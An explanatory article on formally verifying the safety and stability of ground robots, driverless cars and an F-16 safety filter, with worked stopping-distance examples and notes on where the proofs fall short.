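A theorem prover is a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic and finds some of the steps itself. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) used the prover KeYmaera X to show that a wheeled robot avoids obstacles. The robot's software follows the dynamic window algorithm, which considers the arcs the robot could drive next, discards any on which the robot could not stop in time, and picks the best remaining arc. The proof covers every arc that passes the stopping test, so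 it holds whichever of them the robot takes.

The model alternates between software decisions and physical motion. In each cycle the robot may brake, stay put if it has already stopped, or choose a new arc that passes the test. It then moves for at most T seconds before it decides again. The braking power, acceleration and T are symbols instead of numbers, so one proof covers many robots.

KeYmaera X can express that something holds after every possible run of a model, or that it holds after at least one. Avoiding collisions is a statement about every run. Since the cycle can repeat any number of times, the proof needs a condition that is true at the start, that each cycle preserves, and that rules out contact. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, the condition is

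d > v²/(2b),

where v is the robot's speed and b its maximum braking. Apart from the strict inequality, this is the safe set of the robot that drove at a wall.

The test for a new arc has to be stricter, because the robot can't revise its decision for up to T seconds. Suppose it accelerates at its maximum rate A for all of that time. It covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT, and then needs another (v + AT)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives

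d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + vT).

At 2 metres per second, with A and b both 1 metre per second squared and 20 decisions a second, the robot needs 2.20 metres of clearance instead of 2. Without the extra 20 centimetres, it could accelerate for one cycle from 2 metres away. It would then need 2.10 metres to stop but have only 1.90, and it would hit the obstacle at about 0.64 metres per second. Mitsch and colleagues point out that the original description of the dynamic window algorithm neglected this reaction time between decisions.

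Versions of the proof also cover robots with imperfect position measurements or brakes. The margin grows by the largest possible error in the position measurement. If the brakes may deliver only 80 per cent of their nominal power, the margin in the example rises from 2.20 to 2.73 metres. To keep the arithmetic manageable, the test compares the margin with the larger of the sideways and lengthways gaps instead of the straight-line distance. An obstacle on the diagonal must therefore be up to 41 per cent further away than is physically necessary.

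### Four definitions of a safe robot

When obstacles can move, no controller can rule out every collision, because somebody can always drive into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove four properties, which differ in the collisions they hold the robot responsible for:

- Static safety: the robot never touches a stationary obstacle.
- Passive safety: the robot touches no obstacle, moving or stationary, while the robot itself is moving.
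- Passive friendly safety: the robot also leaves each moving obstacle enough room to stop.
- Passive orientation safety: while moving, the robot avoids every obstacle it could see when it chose its arc, and it never drives beyond the area it could see.

The proof of passive safety assumes only that obstacles move no faster than some speed w. The robot in the example takes up to 2.1 seconds to stop, including one cycle of acceleration. In that time, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second could come 3.15 metres closer, so the margin grows from 2.20 to 5.35 metres.

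Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's stopping distance, w²/(2b_o) + τw, where b_o is its braking power and τ its reaction time. For a cart that moves at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and reacts in half a second, this is 1.9 metres, which brings the total to 7.2 metres. The proof must also show that the obstacle can stop within this distance without a collision, which requires only that at least one possible run ends that way.

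The driverless car that halted behind a cone shows the difference between passive safety and passive friendly safety. The approaching driver needed 120 metres to stop, and the formula gives the same distance. The halted car is passively safe even if the driver hits it, but passive friendly safety does not allow it to stop in the path of a driver who is only 100 metres away.

This would be impractical on a motorway, because every car within 120 metres behind would violate the condition. Passive orientation safety suits lanes better, since each vehicle is responsible for avoiding what is in front of it. But it requires the robot to be able to stop before it leaves the area its sensors covered when it chose its arc. If its field of view is γ radians wide, an arc of radius r leaves that field after a distance of γr, so γr must exceed the static margin. With a 90-degree view and a margin of 2.20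 metres, the robot can't choose an arc with a radius below 1.4 metres.

A robot that never moves has all four properties, so the team also proved liveness properties: the safe controllers still let the robot reach waypoints and cross intersections.

### A stability proof in the same prover

KeYmaera X can also handle Tan and Platzer's logical formulas for stability. Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues (2024), in *How Deduction Systems Can Help You To Verify Stability Properties*, use the prover on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a controller balances on its end. The prover can't handle sines and cosines well, so they replace sin θ with θ, which is accurate for small angles. With θ for the angle from upright and ω for the angular speed, the closed loop becomes

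dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = −pθ − qω,

where p and q are positive constants. Apart from a constant factor, their Lyapunov function is

V = (p + qr)θ² + 2rθω + ω²,

where r is any number between 0 and q. Its rate of change is −2prθ² − 2(q − r)ω², because the terms in θω cancel. V is therefore positive and decreasing everywhere except at the equilibrium, for every pendulum in the family. From this the prover derives both halves of asymptotic stability, staying close and converging.

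The pendulum theorem contains no unsafe set, so it would be the same if a shelf stood 10 degrees from upright. In the ground-robot proof, the theorem statement includes the distance to the obstacle, so the prover rejects any argument that allows contact. An engineer could use V to find starting states from which the rod never reaches the shelf, but would need to prove that as a separate theorem.

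A prover also can't check whether the equations describe the machine. In the printed model, gravity pulls the rod back towards upright, as it pulls a hanging pendulum back towards its lowest point. In a real inverted pendulum, gravity pulls the rod away from upright, and p is positive only if the controller is strong enough to overcome it. The reasoning from the equations is still correct. Provers are better at finding gaps in the reasoning, and Gleirscher and colleagues cite an earlier project that found and fixed errors in a handwritten stability proof.

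### A neural network that follows a path

Finding a Lyapunov function by hand gets harder as the system gets more complicated, so researchers now train neural networks to find one. In *Verified Path Following Using Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Reed, Berger and colleagues trained a network to supply a Lyapunov function V for a one-eighth-scale car driving at 0.5 metres per second. Their model has two state variables, cross-track error and heading error. They used a solver's counterexamples in training, as Li, Kurtz and colleagues later did.

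The solver checked a ring of states around the path, from a radius of 0.2 to 0.8, with distance in metres and angle in radians. At every state in this ring, some available steering angle makes V fall. The solver did not check states closer than 0.2, so the theorem guarantees only that the car gets near its path, not that it reaches it. Reed and colleagues warn that the Lyapunov conditions "do not directly ensure safety", because the car can leave the outer edge of the ring while V is still falling. The guarantee therefore covers only the largest level set of V that fits inside that edge.

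Within that set, V bounds the car's deviation from the path. A car that starts on the path but points 0.4 radians (23 degrees) away from it will stray no more than 48 centimetres to one side or 44 to the other. The same V works for curved paths with a radius of at least 1.3 metres. That calculation uses a wheelbase of 30 centimetres. The test car's wheelbase is 34 centimetres, which would raise the minimum radius to about 1.4 metres.

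Obstacles enter only when somebody compares the bound with a map. In one test, the team placed an obstacle just outside the bound and ran each of four controllers 50 times in simulation, with random errors in the starting state. They recorded collisions and tracking errors separately:

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Average largest deviation | Steady-state error |
|--|--|--|--|
| Reed and colleagues' method | 50 of 50 | 0.39 m | 0.0003 |
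| Earlier verified neural controller | 50 of 50 | 0.42 m | 0.0171 |
| Predictive controller, steering cheap | 50 of 50 | 0.43 m | 0.0046 |
| Predictive controller, steering costly | 12 of 50 | 0.74 m | 0.0569 |

A predictive controller plans a few steps ahead and minimises an objective, which here included a penalty for steering. The earlier neural controller's steady-state error was 57 times that of the new method, yet both avoided the obstacle every time. Whether a controller collided depended on its largest deviation near the start, which steady-state error doesn't measure.

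One of the unverified controllers also avoided every collision. The advantage of verification is that the designer knows the bound before the first run. The guarantee didn't cover the whole test, though, because the cars started with the largest heading error it allows, and the random errors must have pushed some of them past it. The test also recorded only whether a car hit the obstacle, not how close it came.

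The theorem allows any steering angle that makes V fall. On the real car, the team first chose the angle that made V fall fastest, but this was always full left or full right, and the car kept overshooting its path. They then had the software predict the effect of 31 steering angles and choose the one with the lowest sum of predicted V and a small penalty for steering. With this controller, the car settled on the path, even from some starting states outside the guaranteed set.

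### Stability without a Lyapunov function

In *A monotonicity framework for stability verification of planar path-following controllers*, Clark and Poonawala verify stability without searching for a Lyapunov function V. For a robot at constant speed with moderate errors, the controller is stable if it turns the robot more to the right whenever the robot is further left of the path or points further to the left. An engineer can check this from recorded data, without a model of the sensors or the motion.

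This test is easy to apply, but a controller can pass it and still not end up on the path. One of their controllers is stable but settles beside the path because it does not correct for the path's curvature. The offset is 2 centimetres in their simulation, where the path has a radius of 50 metres. On a curve with a radius of 2 metres, the same equations give an offset of 44 centimetres.

Speed is another example. Clark and Poonawala observe that a fast robot's cross-track error can grow a lot before it shrinks, and that the robot often crashes into something near the path as a result. They address this by slowing the robot down during sharp turns. The original controller and the slower one both pass the stability test, so the test doesn't show which is safer.

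### Certificates for larger systems

These path followers have only two state variables. Exact calculations like FaSTrack's become impractical beyond about five variables, while the contraction proof for a neural controller covered a system with ten.

Derajić trains networks to estimate the safe set for systems with up to 13 state variables. The training data come from a search over sequences of commands. In these systems the command enters the equations linearly, so the safest choice is always an extreme one, such as full braking or full left, and the search can skip everything in between. Modern hardware can run many branches of the search at once. The trained network is a "barrier candidate", which still needs a proof before it can serve as a certificate.

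Part of the guarantee holds however poorly the network is trained. Derajić defines the safety function as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a correction that can't be negative, and the network learns only the correction. The estimated safe set therefore excludes every state inside a known obstacle. For the robot that drives at a wall, the right correction is the braking distance, which is 2 metres at 2 metres per second. If the network estimates 1 metre instead, contact with the wall is still classed as unsafe. But at 1.5 metres from the wall, the safety value is 0.5, which counts as safe, even though the robot can no longer stop in time.

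### Alice at the intersection

A proof about one component may also not cover what happens when several interact. In 2007, Caltech's driverless car Alice passed two of the three tasks in the qualifying event for the DARPA Urban Challenge. In the third, which involved left turns into traffic, it got stuck at a sharp corner, stuttering in the middle of an intersection, and nearly caused a collision.

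In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues trace the failure of Alice, a self-driving car, to three reasonable rules. The planner could command a sharp left turn at low speed. To protect the steering, the controller limited how sharply the car could steer at low speed. The obstacle-avoidance system braked hard whenever the car came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path. Alice couldn't steer sharply enough to follow the turn, so it strayed from the path. The obstacle-avoidance system then slowed the car, which restricted the steering even more, and the cycle repeated.

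In their model, the largest steering angle is proportional to speed. With one set of values they use, a wheelbase of 3.5 metres and 0.1 radians of steering for each metre per second, the car's tightest turn has a radius of about 6.4 metres at 5 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the radius is 35 metres, wider than most intersections.

The team had run thousands of hours of simulation and driven more than 300 miles without finding the fault, because it occurred only with a particular combination of path, speed and braking. Afterwards they proved two properties of the planner and controller together. The first, which they call safety, is that the car never deviates from its path by more than a fixed bound. The second, progress, is that the car reaches one waypoint after another.

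The proof uses a series of nested sets, each with tighter limits on the deviation and on the steering angle the controller commands. On a straight segment the car stays in its current set and, if the segment is long enough, moves into a smaller one. At a corner the path changes direction, so the error jumps. The car can take a sharper corner after a long segment than after a short one because it has had more time to reduce its error. This gives the planner a rule that relates the length of each segment to the angle of the next turn.

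The proof also requires that the obstacle-avoidance system brake only above a certain speed and release the brakes before the car gets too slow to steer. Allowing sharper turns raises that speed. The original team had not worked out this trade-off and had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues conclude that the design was sound but the parameters were badly chosen. In simulation, the car turned left cleanly on a path that obeyed the rule and stuttered as before on one that broke it.

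"Safety" has a narrow meaning here because the theorem doesn't include obstacles. Under its assumptions, the car's speed never falls below a positive minimum, so the theorem doesn't cover a car that stops for a pedestrian. It does show that the car would not have stuttered, which was a large part of what went wrong in 2007.

### Testing for broken invariants

Engineers often test robot software by feeding it unusual inputs and checking whether it crashes. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* that this misses the faults that matter most, because software can keep running while the robot does something dangerous. They replayed recorded messages between a robot's programs, changed individual values, and checked whether the robot broke an invariant, which is a condition that must always hold, such as a speed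 limit.

The clearest result comes from an unmanned ground vehicle, the only one of their proprietary systems whose developers supplied a written safety specification. Of its 27 bugs, 22 came to light only because the team checked invariants. In four open-source robots the figure was 9 of 34. There the team had to work out the invariants from the documentation, so it may have missed some that the developers had in mind. (For two of the other proprietary systems, the paper's text and table disagree.)

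Many of the faults were simple:

- A drone's software kept the speed in each direction below the limit, but not the overall speed. With a limit of 3 metres per second, a drone moving at 2.5 in two perpendicular directions travels at 3.5.
- In several systems, negative commands got past the speed limit.
- A warehouse robot's arm bent its joints beyond their specified angles after receiving malformed values.
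- An assistance robot's arm could hit the robot's own body.

The team reported the last of these to the developers, who did not fix it. The collision later happened in use and damaged the tool at the end of the arm beyond repair.

None of these checks asks whether the robot converges to anything.

### A safety filter on an F-16

A run-time assurance system monitors another controller while it operates and intervenes when necessary. Mitsch and colleagues suggest using their stopping test this way, to check the decisions of an unverified controller.

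Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a safety filter for the VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Many times during a flight, the filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. If the aircraft could complete this turn from its current state without breaking any limit, the state is safe. The smallest margin during the simulated turn is h. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

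command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup, where λ = exp(−βh).

The constant β determines how early the filter intervenes. If h were in feet and β were 0.005, the backup would have 8 per cent of the control at a margin of 500 feet, 61 per cent at 100 feet and all of it at zero. At the edge of the safe set, the aircraft therefore flies the backup turn, which by definition breaks no limit. This filter takes over gradually, unlike the system that rescued the unconscious F-16 student in 2016, which took over completely.

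The team completed 14 tests in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California between 9 and 20 September 2024. In these tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. It stayed in that range throughout, and the pilot always kept some control. In other tests, it had to stay on one side of an invisible fence. In one of these, the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle subjects the pilot to 3.9 g, just inside the test's limit of 4 g.

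The aircraft exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues had restricted only the command, assuming that the aircraft's response would rise to the commanded value without overshooting. The real response is more complicated and did overshoot. They report that all 14 tests succeeded, so they evidently didn't count this as a failure. They suggest adding a safety margin to the command or using a better model.

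Another flaw was that the aircraft bounced gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as control passed back and forth between pilot and filter. It stayed within its limits but did not settle. The team could have damped the motion by giving the filter more control near the limits, but they wanted to leave that control with the pilot. That choice is reasonable for a test with limits high above the ground, but fourteen tests on one aircraft can't show how well it would work close to terrain.

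### Lane position and collisions in UN rules

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets separate requirements for stability and safety in automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed without constant supervision. The system must keep the car inside its lane and aim for a stable sideways position to avoid confusing other road users. It must also detect an imminent collision and respond with an emergency manoeuvre.

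The rule for vehicles that cut in resembles the robot's stopping test. Provided the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. Multiplying by v turns this into a distance, v²/12 + 0.35v, which is the braking distance at 6 metres per second squared plus 0.35 seconds of reaction time. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second it is about 12 metres.

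### Unseen obstacles, wrong models and missing harms

A safety proof covers only the obstacles in its model. Derajić's construction excludes known obstacles from the safe set, but it can't exclude a crane that is missing from the map. A robot can allow for obstacles beyond its sensor range by staying slow enough to stop within that range. For the robot in the stopping example, a range of 2 metres would limit its speed to about 1.9 metres per second. This limit doesn't prevent collisions with obstacles that the sensors fail to detect, such as a glass door.

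The model of the robot can be wrong as well. Suppose the robot accelerates for one cycle from exactly 2.20 metres, as the stopping test allows, but its brakes deliver only 0.8 metres per second squared instead of 1. It hits the obstacle at about 0.9 metres per second. A monitor that compares the robot's motion with the model would detect the weak brakes, but only after the robot had started to brake, too late to prevent the collision. Testing the brakes regularly at a safe distance would reveal the problem sooner.

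Other harms go unchecked because nobody included them in the unsafe set. Mitsch and colleagues note that an informal requirement can leave open whether a slow bump counts as a collision, so the designer must decide. A proof that the assistance robot's arm never touched an outside obstacle would have remained valid even while the arm was striking the robot's own body.
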